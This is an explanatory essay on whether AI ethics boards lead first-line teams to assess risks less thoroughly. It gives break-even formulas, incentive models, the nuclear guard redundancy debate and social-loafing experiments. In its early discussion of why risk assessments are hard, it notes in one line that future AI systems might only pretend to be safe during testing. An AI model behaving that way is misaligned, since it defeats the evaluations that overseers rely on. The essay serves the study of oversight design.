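# When Teams Rely on an AI Ethics Board and Assess Risks Less Thoroughly

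## What ethics boards do and why teams might come to rely on them

An AI ethics board is a group meant to promote ethical conduct at a company that develops or deploys artificial intelligence (AI). Some boards are internal and made up of employees, while others are separate legal entities that work for the company under contract. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six things such a board could do: advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethics principles, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

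A board that supports risk assessments can do harm even if it makes no mistakes. Other teams may work less carefully because they know the board will look at their work. Slackening is a drop in a team's thoroughness caused by having a second check. If a team slackens enough, the company finds fewer dangers with two checks than it did with one.

### Who assesses the risks of an AI system

Schuett and colleagues use "risk" to mean the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Assessing risks means listing what could go wrong (identification), estimating how likely and how bad each item is (analysis), and deciding whether the company can accept what remains (evaluation).

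Suppose a company plans to release a new language model in six weeks. An assessing team of eight engineers and researchers has the first responsibility for finding and evaluating its risks. They go through a catalogue of known hazards and a database of past incidents, note that the model might help someone break into computer systems, and measure how well it can do so. They also test the safety filter, the software that blocks dangerous requests, in twelve languages. Then they write a sixty-page report that ends in a recommendation. A week before the release, an ethics board of seven outsiders, all with other jobs, will discuss the report in a three-hour meeting.

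Schuett and colleagues give several reasons why risk assessments are hard: the risks change quickly, nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable, developers are often remote from the people their systems affect, and future systems might only pretend to be safe during a test. A team could always look for one more hazard or run one more test, so it can also stop a little earlier than it used to and hand over a document that looks much the same.

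Companies have begun to ask for more in such documents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The long-term aim, still an aspiration for OpenAI, is a "safety case", a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

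Many industries divide the work of managing risk according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) published the current version and updated it in September 2024. The teams that make and sell the product form the first line and own its risks. Specialised functions such as risk management and compliance form the second line, which helps, monitors and challenges the product teams. Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of management and tells the board of directors whether the other two lines are doing their job.

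*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how an AI company could apply the three lines model. Research leads and product managers would have first responsibility for risk, and the executive above them, such as the chief technology officer, would have final responsibility. An ethics board could do third-line work alongside internal audit if it is independent of management. This is consistent with Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide for internal auditors, because the lines in the current model are roles that a company can fill with different bodies. When Schuett wrote, he found no public evidence that large technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the model.

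In that scheme, the eight people in the example belong to the first line. A second check means any later review of their work by another body, whether that body counts as second line, third line or neither.

### Boards at AI companies in late 2026

OpenAI has two bodies that come close to the board in the example, though neither is called an ethics board. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of models and recommends safeguards, while the chief executive or someone he designates decides on the release. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a memorandum with California's attorney general gives this committee the authority to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*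 (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, but this wording leaves open which determinations are reviewed and how thoroughly.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company less directly. It is designed to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. Stokel-Walker notes that the company's stock-market prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The trust promotes good conduct through its choice of directors, so a team assessing risks would have little reason to expect it to review a list of hazards.

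In a report marking the fifth anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board, the board's co-chair said that such a body can help keep uses of AI in line with a company's principles and values (IBM, 2024). Four bodies that might all be considered ethics boards can check a team's work to very different degrees.

### The concern as its authors stated it

In the section on risk assessments in their April 2023 preprint, Schuett and colleagues briefly discuss how an ethics board could make other teams less careful. They write that some companies already take extensive measures before a release and that it is unclear how much a board would add, but that one more layer of defence seems generally desirable where catastrophe is possible. However, they warn that "If other teams rely on the board's work, they might assess risks less thoroughly." They think such reliance does most harm when the board cannot do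 the work properly, for instance because it can only perform sanity checks. They suggest that clear communication of expectations and appropriate incentives could reduce the effect.

They cite no study of teams that became less thorough, give no example, and do not say which incentives they have in mind. The passage is a plausible conjecture from people who, on balance, favour the extra layer, and it should be weighed as a conjecture until there is evidence for it.

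They also do not define a sanity check. The term usually means a brief second check of whether an assessment looks plausible, without redoing it. In the example, the seven board members would probably notice if the sixty pages contained nothing about computer break-ins, or if the same risk were "low" on page 10 and "high" on page 50. But suppose the team tested the safety filter in three languages this time instead of twelve, and wrote that the filter had held up "in several languages". That sentence is plausible, and to find out how many languages were tested, someone on the board would have to ask for the raw results or run the tests again. A three-hour meeting leaves no time for either.

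Boards with so little time are common. Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 that none of the existing external boards seemed to require full-time work. The ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had two official meetings a year, with contact between meetings as needed. They also argue that members' time is crucial when a board supports assessments before a release, because the cases are complex and the stakes high. They do not connect this with their remark about sanity checks, but the two are related, because external boards normally work in conditions close to those in which they expect less thorough assessment by teams to do the most damage.

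The concern also affects the argument for having a board at all. Defence in depth is the principle that several layers of protection are safer than one, since each may stop what another lets through. OpenAI relies on it for its models and says that multiple layers reduce dependence on any single safeguard. This works if adding a layer leaves the others as strong as they were. A sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) does not get weaker when someone installs a monitoring program next to it, but people may well become less careful when they learn that someone else will check their work. Whether adding a board still reduces risk overall depends on how much the board catches and how much less careful the team becomes, and a short calculation can find the point at which the board starts to increase risk.

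### Three routes to slackening

Why would eight conscientious people test three languages instead of twelve? There are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A board may give teams less reason to be careful. Economists speak of moral hazard when someone takes less care because another party bears part of the loss. A driver with full theft insurance, for example, has less reason to lock the car. Without a board, a flaw that the team misses is released with the model, and the team is held responsible. With a board, the flaw might be caught in review and cause only a week's delay. Suppose the team believes that the board would catch half the flaws the team misses. Testing the other nine languages would still take ten working days, but it would prevent only half as many public failures as it would without a board. The team may therefore cut the tests even if its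 estimate of the board is correct.

If the board is only a sanity check, teams should have little temptation to rely on it, because a team that knows how little the board can find also knows that it will miss most of the team's omissions. But teams may still be tempted if approval protects them from blame even when the board has caught nothing, which seems to me a much nastier case to design against.

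Once the board has signed off, the team shares responsibility for any later failure, so it has less to lose by being careless, even if the board has found no flaws. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) is weak evidence from another field that people notice this benefit. Some of the computer security researchers in the study appreciated sharing responsibility with a review board. Participants named such boards as the most common prompt to consider ethics, but rarely as a prompt to think about it deeply. These findings do not show that they took less care than they would have without a board.

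The team may also overestimate the board, assuming that its review is thorough because its members are eminent and it can stop the release. A board with that power may still be unable to find a reason to use it. People can easily form the same impression of any outside check. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards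 for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. An engineer who remembered only the September promise would expect far more from these assessors than they can deliver, though nobody has reported that any team relied on them in this way.

Finally, it may be that nobody feels responsible. Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, engineers might leave the question of whether a new model manipulates lonely users to the board because they consider it an ethical matter, while the board assumes that the engineers have measured it. Schuett describes such gaps, in which two teams each wrongly assume that the other is handling a risk. This is confusion about who does what, whereas loafing can occur even when everyone knows the task is shared, but both are more likely when a task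 has no single owner. He also reports an old complaint, which arose from the use of the three lines model in banks, that the model gives a false sense of security because nobody is really in charge when several people are.

Schuett thinks the model can close these gaps because it assigns each role to someone. He and the critics disagree about whether people act on the roles an organisation chart gives them. He concedes that no public data show how often such gaps contribute to AI incidents, and that the question remains speculative.

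The two remedies that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier mention suit some of these routes better than others. Telling the team exactly what the board will check corrects an overestimate of the board. It does little about moral hazard, because a team that understands the board's role can still benefit from its presence, so that problem has to be addressed through incentives. An unowned task needs a named owner, and a statement of expectations can provide one only if it covers each hazard separately. Their warning about sanity checks makes most sense if teams overestimate the board or if its approval shields them from blame. A team that knew a check was weak, and was still held responsible for every failure, would have little reason to rely on it.

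### Weak boards and boards for show

A team slackens when it assesses risks less thoroughly with a board than it would have without one. A board can be useless without causing slackening. If the eight people test all twelve languages as they always have, and the board finds nothing they missed, the company has wasted an afternoon and some fees, but the number of escaped flaws (serious flaws that both the team and the board miss) is the same as before.

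*ESR* (2021), a paper on an ethics and society review for AI research, discusses how its board might approve an algorithm for sorting patients by urgency that later turns out to encode racial bias. The board might miss the problem, and the researchers might not think to check for it either. The paper doesn't claim that the researchers would have checked if there had been no board, so the example doesn't show that relying on a board leads teams to assess risks less thoroughly.

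A company may also keep a board mainly to help its reputation. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for ethics principles that serve mainly as public relations, and a board can serve the same purpose. Such a board mainly misleads customers, journalists and regulators. Employees who know it is for show have no reason to rely on it to find flaws, though they may still welcome its approval as protection from blame. The worst case is when employees take the board seriously, because they may then rely on it to find flaws that it won't catch.

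These cases look alike from outside because in each one a serious flaw reaches the public after a board has approved the release. Telling them apart requires knowing how thorough the team was before the board existed, or how thorough similar teams are without a board. In the example, the board's minutes would be of little help, and a better place to start would be the test logs from the previous release, which covered twelve languages.

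## Calculating when a second check makes things worse

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of serious flaws that the team finds when it works alone, and let p' be the share it finds once there is a board. Of the serious flaws that the team misses, let q be the share that the board finds.

Without a board, a share 1 − p of the flaws escapes. With a board, a flaw escapes only if the team misses it and the board then misses it too, so the share is (1 − p')(1 − q). The board does net harm when

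(1 − p')(1 − q) > 1 − p,

which rearranges to

p' < (p − q)/(1 − q).

Suppose the eight people in the example would find 80 of every 100 serious flaws on their own. If the board catches half of what they miss, the break-even point is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 60%. At that point the team misses 40 flaws and the board catches 20 of them, so 20 escape, the same number as without a board. If the board only does a sanity check and catches 10%, the break-even point is 77.8%. The team then misses about 22 flaws and the board catches two, so 20 escape again. A decline of little more than two flaws in a hundred is therefore enough to cancel the benefit of the sanity check.

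| Team's rate alone | Break-even if q = 10% | Break-even if q = 25% | Break-even if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.6% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Good teams have the least room to slacken. A team that finds 95% of flaws leaves so few for the board that a sanity check can make up for a fall of only about half a percentage point in the team's detection rate. If q is at least as high as p, the formula gives zero or less, so no amount of slackening can make the company worse off than it was with the team alone.

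The formula counts all serious flaws equally. If some are much worse than others, p and q should be shares of the expected damage instead. The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the board never makes a good assessment worse and that the company doesn't take on more risk because it has a board.

### Why the board's detection rate is easy to overestimate

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) estimates the benefit of a second check by multiplying two failure rates. If a person is 80% accurate and an AI system is 60% accurate, the chance that both miss a hazard is 20% times 40%, or 8%, a gain of 12 percentage points over the person alone. The paper acknowledges that the gain depends on the two making different mistakes and on the person heeding the AI system's prompts, and it mentions complacency as a risk. But the 8% figure assumes that the errors are independent and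 that the person works as carefully as before.

Independence matters because q covers only the flaws that the team missed. If the board finds fifty of a hundred known flaws in a test, that doesn't make q 50%, because the team would have found most of those fifty too. Competent people have already overlooked the flaws that reach the board, and the board may overlook them for the same reasons.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method from the nuclear industry, allows for this. It starts with the probability that an action would fail on its own and raises it towards 1 if the previous action failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combines THERP's equations into one, in which the degree of dependence, a, runs from 0 to 100%. For an ethics board, q is then (1 − a) times the rate at which the board would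 catch flaws if its errors were independent of the team's. The results below are for a board that would independently catch half of all flaws and a team with p = 80%.

| Dependence in THERP | a | q | Break-even for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Low | 5% | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 42.9% | 65.0% |
| High | 50% | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

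The levels are conventions. Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no basis for them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Their own estimates, from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100%. However, each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions. The data therefore don't show how dependent a board is on a team, though they do suggest that zero is a poor default.

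Two checks can share a blind spot because they rely on the same wrong definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose maintainers computed seven published counts in two ways, using different programming languages and data structures. The two computations agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong, one of them more than fourfold too high. Both programs had imported the same list of constants, which gave the wrong meanings for status codes in the source catalogue. An ethics board that works from the team's own catalogue of hazards has the same problem. If the catalogue omits the manipulation of lonely users, having more people review it will not help.

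Adding more layers does not solve this. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates the chance that several safety techniques, each with a 1% chance of failure, all fail at once. If five techniques fail independently, the chance is one in ten billion. If all five share one weakness that accounts for every failure, the chance is still 1%.

Slackening can also lower q, because a board that reads only what the team submits has less information when the team submits less. Suppose the board catches 50% of missed flaws when it receives the usual sixty pages with full test results, but 30% when it receives a thinner report. If the team's detection rate falls from 80% to 65%, 17.5% of flaws escape when q is 50%, which is still better than the 20% that would escape with no board and a careful team. When q is 30%, 24.5% escape, and the company would have been better off without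 the board. A company that measured q before the team slackened would wrongly conclude that the board helps.

Carelessness can also work the other way and raise q, because a careless team misses easier flaws, and a board that does a full review might catch more of these than of the obscure ones that used to reach it. A sanity check benefits much less, because it finds only flaws that are visible in the team's write-up. If one missed flaw in seven is visible there, and the board notices 70% of these and nothing else, its overall q is 10%. For flaws that only the raw results would reveal, q is zero, and the break-even point is the team's own 80%. A team that tests three languages instead of twelve misses flaws of this kind, so the board makes up for none of the lost testing.

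### How much work the team chooses to do

The break-even formula gives how much less thorough a team can become before adding a second check makes things worse. Predicting how much less thorough the team will become requires a model of how it decides when to stop assessing risks. The model below is invented for illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

A system contains one serious flaw. After e days of work the team has found it with probability 1 − exp(−e/10), so early days are more productive than later ones. If the flaw escapes, the team suffers a loss L equal to 50 days of work, through blame, emergency repairs and damage to careers. If the board catches the flaw, the team suffers a loss B. The team can't observe q and acts on the rate it believes in. Its expected loss from missing the flaw is therefore

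C = (1 − believed q) × L + (believed q) × B.

The team chooses e to minimise e + C × exp(−e/10). One more day of assessment reduces the expected loss by (C/10) × exp(−e/10), so the team stops when this reduction falls to one day. That happens at e = 10 × ln(C/10), where ln is the natural logarithm. The team's chance of having missed the flaw is then 10/C.

In all four cases below, any board there is does a sanity check and really catches 10% of what the team misses.

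| Case | C | Days of work | Team misses | Flaw escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No board | 50 | 16.1 | 20% | 20% |
| B = 0, team believes q is 10% | 45 | 15.0 | 22% | 20% |
| B = 0, team believes q is 50% | 25 | 9.2 | 40% | 36% |
| B = L, any belief | 50 | 16.1 | 20% | 18% |

When a caught flaw has no consequences for the team, and the team correctly estimates that the board catches 10% of the flaws the team misses, it works about a day less than it would alone. This exactly cancels the board's contribution, so the company saves a day of the team's time but is no safer. If the team instead thinks the board catches half of those flaws, it works seven days less, and the risk of an escaped flaw nearly doubles. When a caught flaw is as bad for the team as an escaped one, the team has no reason to care what the board can do. It works as long as it would alone, and the board reduces the risk of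 an escaped flaw by 10%.

In this model a board does net harm whenever

(believed q) × (1 − B/L) > true q.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggested clear expectations, which correct the team's belief about q, and incentives, which raise B, though harsher consequences for a caught flaw can also tempt a team to conceal what it knows. Each remedy can partly replace the other. If the team believes q is 50%, B must be at least 40 days' worth before the sanity check stops doing harm. If better communication lowers that belief to 20%, 25 days' worth is enough. If the belief is exactly right, any B above zero leaves the company a little safer than it was.

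Psychologists studying effort have identified the same variables. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, start from the premise that a person's effort depends on how reliable they think the other parts of the system are, which is the believed q. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, attributes lost effort to people who see no value in contributing, no link between their contribution and the result, or too high a cost. In the model, a high believed q weakens the link between the team's work and the loss it hopes to avoid.

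Neither remedy is enough if the board's approval shields the team from blame. Suppose the team's loss from a flaw that escapes after approval is 30 days' worth of work instead of 50. If the team knows that q is 10% and B is zero, it works 9.9 days and misses the flaw 37% of the time, and the flaw escapes 33% of the time. Raising B to 30, to match the loss from an escape, lowers the escape rate only to 30%. A sanity check catches so few flaws that B rarely applies, so most of the team's motivation has to come from L. A company with a weak board should therefore first make sure that approval does not reduce the team's responsibility for flaws that escape.

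*Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026), a preliminary draft in economic theory, reaches a related result about pay. An analyst writes a report, and reviewers then revise it. Nobody can observe how much effort she put in. Ye calls the chance that review leaves a correct report correct S, and the chance that it repairs a mistaken one R, which corresponds to q. If the company rewards the analyst when the final decision is correct, the reward's effect on her effort is proportional to S − R. If it rewards her when the final decision agrees with her first report, the effect is proportional to S + R − 1. As long as both quantities are positive, agreement is at least as good a basis for pay as correctness when R is one half or more.

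With S at 95%, a reward for a correct outcome has a strength of 0.85 if the review repairs 10% of mistakes, but only 0.15 if it repairs 80%. A reward for agreement has strengths of 0.05 and 0.75 respectively. A bonus for assessments that pass the board unchanged would be nearly useless with a sanity check, because careless assessments would pass too. Ye shows that if the company can eventually learn the truth and has kept the first report, it does best to judge that report directly and ignore what the reviewers did to it. This is equivalent to the case B = L. For some harms, however, the company learns the truth only years later or never.

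The model so far covers a single release, but over several years a team that does less testing may also become worse at it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that has a routine checker and also invests in human skill. A better checker reduces the value of additional skill, so the organisation never invests more than it would have and may invest less. In the paper's long-run illustration, it has less skill at every later date than an otherwise identical organisation with a worse checker. Accepting this can be right, since the better checker lowers the best achievable expected cost overall. But when the checker is missing, detection can be worse than if the checker had never improved. By analogy, dissolving a board that teams have relied on for five years might not restore p, leaving the company with the lower p' and no second check until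 people had relearned the work.

### What depends on the assumed curve

Neither the break-even formula nor the fourth case depends on how detection improves with effort. If B equals L, the team faces the same problem as it did without a board, and the share of escaped flaws falls by exactly q. If B is below L, a higher believed q never makes the team work more, and this too holds for any detection curve.

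The exact tie in the second case depends on the curve. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers checking an AI system's output. They call the exponential curve a commonly used form and also give an alternative, 1 − 1/(1 + αs), where s is effort and α measures the checker's skill. That curve has a longer tail, so the last flaws take a great deal of work to find. A third possibility is a finite list that the team could complete. In the table below, this would take about 45 days, and the chance of a miss is proportional to the square of the work remaining. All three curves are set so that a team without a board misses 20%.

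| Curve | No board | B = 0, correct belief | B = 0, believed q of 50% | B = L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail | 20% | 19% | 25% | 18% |
| Exponential | 20% | 20% | 36% | 18% |
| Finite list | 20% | 22% | 72% | 18% |

With a long tail of risks, a sanity check helps slightly if the team judges it correctly, and the board does harm only if the team believes q is above 19%. With a finite list of risks, the board does harm even if the team understands it perfectly. The damage from overestimating the board varies enormously, so the 36% is not a reliable forecast.

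The working paper *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) explains the pattern by considering a group whose members each watch a system for errors independently. If everyone misses an error, the system crashes and each member is punished. Each member weighs the effort of watching against the punishment multiplied by the chance that all the others miss the error. Adding a member lowers this chance, so the others watch less carefully.

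Cheng proves that the additional member makes a crash less likely only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring is greater than 1. This elasticity measures how sharply the effort needed to remove one more percentage point of misses rises as misses become rarer. If that effort rises steeply, relaxing a little saves a lot of effort, so people relax only slightly. If it rises gently, they relax so much that the group becomes less reliable. The elasticity is exactly 1 for the exponential curve, which is why 20% stays at 20%. It is 2 for the long tail and one half for the finite list.

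The members in Cheng's model are equals who all choose their effort, whereas a board has a roughly fixed amount of time. None of them is punished for an error that a colleague catches, so the theorem covers only B = 0. Cheng gives no data on the elasticity, which probably differs between parts of an assessment. Working through twelve languages or a catalogue of known hazards resembles the finite list, while searching for hazards nobody has thought of has a long tail. If the elasticity differs in this way, reliance on a board would do the most damage in routine testing.

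Real choices also come in large steps. Suppose testing the nine remaining languages takes ten days and has a 30% chance of revealing the flaw. The team runs the tests if 0.3 × C exceeds ten days, which is the case when B = 0 and the team believes q is below one third. It tests all nine languages if it believes q is 30%, but none if it believes q is 35%. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in their model, where a tiny difference in a worker's ability to check can determine whether they do a task by hand or give it to an AI system. A company could therefore see no drop in testing for several releases and then stop testing all nine languages at once, only because the board had built a good reputation.

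### The argument about nuclear guards

The best-known debate about this problem concerns guards at nuclear power plants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts told the US Congress that the plants needed more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the plants less secure because of common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

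A common-mode error is a fault that disables all the components at once. An aircraft with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its thrust, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy it. Likewise, each new guard might be an insider who lets attackers in. An ethics board could also cause a failure, for example by persuading the team that a real hazard is harmless. If p is 80%, q is 10% and the team doesn't slacken, the board does net harm when it persuades the team to dismiss more than one in forty of the flaws the team had found.

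Social shirking happens when guards make less effort because they expect their colleagues to respond. Overcompensation happens when managers take on more risk because they feel safer. An AI company might release more dangerous models, or release them sooner, because it has a board. If this increases the number of serious flaws by more than 11%, it cancels the benefit of a sanity check, even if the team works as hard as ever. If the board catches half of what the team misses, the number of serious flaws would have to more than double to cancel the benefit.

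Bunn (2004) replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He accepted that guards are not like spare parts, since they affect one another's performance, and added other reasons performance might decline, such as overtime and hurried recruitment. But he objected to Sagan's numbers. Sagan's shirking model began with a guard who is 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, so six guards achieved nothing. If the guards work independently, the force is 84% effective with two guards and 56% effective with five. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. Five guards then reach about 92%, and the force's effectiveness declines slowly as more are added. Multiplying by 0.95 takes the force to nearly 100%.

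Even in Sagan's pessimistic version, the second guard is worth having, because each guard is 60% effective and the second catches most of what the first misses. A sanity check is a much weaker second guard. If the first guard's effectiveness fell from 75% to 60% in the same way, but the second caught only 10% of what the first missed, failures would rise from 25% to 36%. Bunn's reply is therefore reassuring mainly for companies that set up a strong board. *How a System Backfires* reports that George Apostolakis, in the same debate, questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy, since each one may not be able to perform the required function. The same doubt applies to the board in the example.

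Bunn also thought a larger force might make each guard more effective. Some guards said they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight if there were more of them. Similarly, a team might put more work into a report that it expects competent people to question. In the formula, p' would then be higher than p, and the board would help both by making the team more thorough and by adding a second check.

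Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer, with managers who hire guards until security reaches a target. Common-mode error made the system backfire. Overcompensation alone did not, but it left the system vulnerable to common-mode error. With shirking alone, the managers reached their target but ended up with more guards than they should have needed.

The managers in that last result recover only because they keep hiring. In the conference version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan assumes that a site needs the strength of ten fully effective guards, that effectiveness drops to 70% when there are twelve, and that it never falls below 55%. Twelve guards then have the strength of only 8.4, so the managers have made security worse. They don't regain the strength of ten fully effective guards until they have about 17. A company that adds one ethics board and stops is in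 the same position as the managers with twelve guards.

All the values in the simulation are assumptions, as are those in Sagan's model and Bunn's alternatives. Bunn wrote that no public data showed how strong these effects were. In a panel recording on *Insider Threats* (2017), a podcast from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats. Bunn proposed collecting the missing data on guards through mock attacks on forces of different sizes. He wanted outsiders to design these exercises because he doubted that the guards would seriously consider that they might be shirking.

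## Judging from experiments whether teams do less when a second check follows

Bunn wanted mock attacks because nobody knew how much guards relax when colleagues share their post. Psychologists have tested the same question on a smaller scale, with people who monitor machines or search images for defects. They compare how hard people work when someone else makes the same check with how hard others work alone. This difference in effort is the gap between p and p' in the formula.

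Ringelmann made the best-known early measurement of social loafing. He reported in 1913 that pairs pulling a rope pulled 7% less than their combined strength, and groups of eight 51% less (Bertović, 2016, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*). Poor coordination could explain some of this, since people rarely pull at exactly the same moment. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues ruled that out by showing that people still pulled less hard when they pulled alone but believed others were pulling with them.

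The strongest evidence of loafing comes from people who check something at the same time, like two operators watching one control panel. An ethics board that receives a finished report checks after the team does, like a radiologist reading an X-ray that a colleague has already read.

### When two people check at the same time

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment in Berlin with 36 people, nearly all students. Each ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, handling three tasks at once. In one task, an automatic controller diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers, one after another, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. One group worked alone. The experimenters told the other group that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers, and that only the pair's joint performance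 would count.

People who worked alone verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average. Those with a partner verified 85, about a quarter fewer. Between them, the two partners verified 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone. During the session, people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the gap between them grew.

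Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but their averages show a somewhat smaller loss. If both partners had worked as hard as someone alone, and their lapses had been independent, the pair would have verified about 137 diagnoses. Loafing therefore removed about half of the possible gain, and with 36 participants the other half is hard to distinguish from chance.

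*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments of this kind, in which the controller sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. Another group who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback afterwards each did about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

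Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had already found in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* that expecting individual feedback reduces loafing. In both studies, participants were to get the feedback only after the task, so the feedback itself can't have helped them do it better. Loafing fell because people expected someone to look at their individual records.

People's effort also depends on what they believe about their partner. Bertović describes an experiment by Marold (2011) in which people who heard that their partner was motivated still did less than people working alone, whereas those who heard that their partner might be slacking worked harder to make up for it, which psychologists call social compensation. We would expect this if effort depends on the believed q, and it gives some support to the idea that a team will work harder if it knows how little its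 board can do.

But the partners in these pairs worked at the same time, so either could skip a diagnosis in the hope that the other was verifying it. In the example, the board starts only after the eight-person team has handed over a finished report.

### When one person checks after another

Experiments on sequential checks are rarer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the few earlier ones and reports two new ones.

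In the oldest of these experiments, Conte and Jacobs tested their premise about effort by having people look for errors in a document. People who followed a highly reliable first reader spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not reduce their effort.

Bertović's first experiment comes closest to the concern about ethics boards. Participants searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks, pores and similar defects. Those who believed a second inspector would repeat the search after them did no worse than those who worked alone. Bertović measured performance by the share of defects found, so a small drop in effort that did not reduce that share would not have shown up.

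In Bertović's second experiment, some of the second inspectors were told that the person before them was highly experienced. They were no less careful as a result, though Bertović had expected them to be. The first inspector had found only 66% of the defects, and the second inspectors could see this as they worked. Seeing a colleague's errors seems to have influenced them more than the colleague's reputation did. An assessing team rarely sees its board's errors this way, because the flaws that a board misses may stay hidden for months.

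Cymek and Manzey (2022) returned to the simulated chemical plant, this time with a quality check that two people made in turn. When the second person could not see the first person's verdicts (a blinded check), neither person loafed. When the second person could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they checked substantially less and didn't spend the saved time on their other tasks. In both versions, the first person worked as hard as someone working alone. The pairs still found more defects than single people.

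Cymek tested whether this would also happen to people with only one task. She modelled the task on mammography, in which two radiologists often read the same images. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E and ignored the letter F. The images were blurred except where participants moved a small sharpening window, so the computer could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. Each block of 80 images contained only nine targets. A coloured frame warned participants when they took more than about nine seconds per image, but they could search for as long as they liked.

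The first experiment was blinded. Twenty people worked alone, 19 believed they were making the first of two inspections, and 21 believed they were making the second. The instructions said that only the pair's combined result would count. Cymek had predicted loafing in both positions but found none.

The second experiment, with 57 people, was not blinded. First inspectors knew that their partner would see their marks. Second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner, though Cymek had scripted them. For three blocks, every target was marked. In the last block, none of the nine targets was marked, so the second inspector had to find them all.

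| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found per block of nine | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Blinded: share of image examined | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Non-blinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Non-blinded: targets found in last block | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Non-blinded: false alarms | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

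In the blinded experiment, pairs found 71% of the targets and people alone found 40%. For comparison, Cymek reports that two independent inspectors, each as good as a person working alone, would find 64.93%, but the miss rate she gives for people alone, 5.42 targets out of nine, implies 63.7%. The pairs beat either figure because both the first and the second inspectors found somewhat more than people alone, perhaps by chance. Second inspectors found about 42% of the targets their partners had missed (the quantity q), only slightly below the 46% they found of all targets. Two strangers who search the same images without seeing each other's marks therefore find targets almost independently.

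In the non-blinded experiment, second inspectors searched each image for 21% less time than first inspectors, a statistically significant difference. They searched for 8% less time than people working alone, which could be due to chance. They were also much more reluctant to mark anything. They agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, though this difference narrowly missed significance. Cymek suspects they deliberately adopted what she calls "a quick-check mentality".

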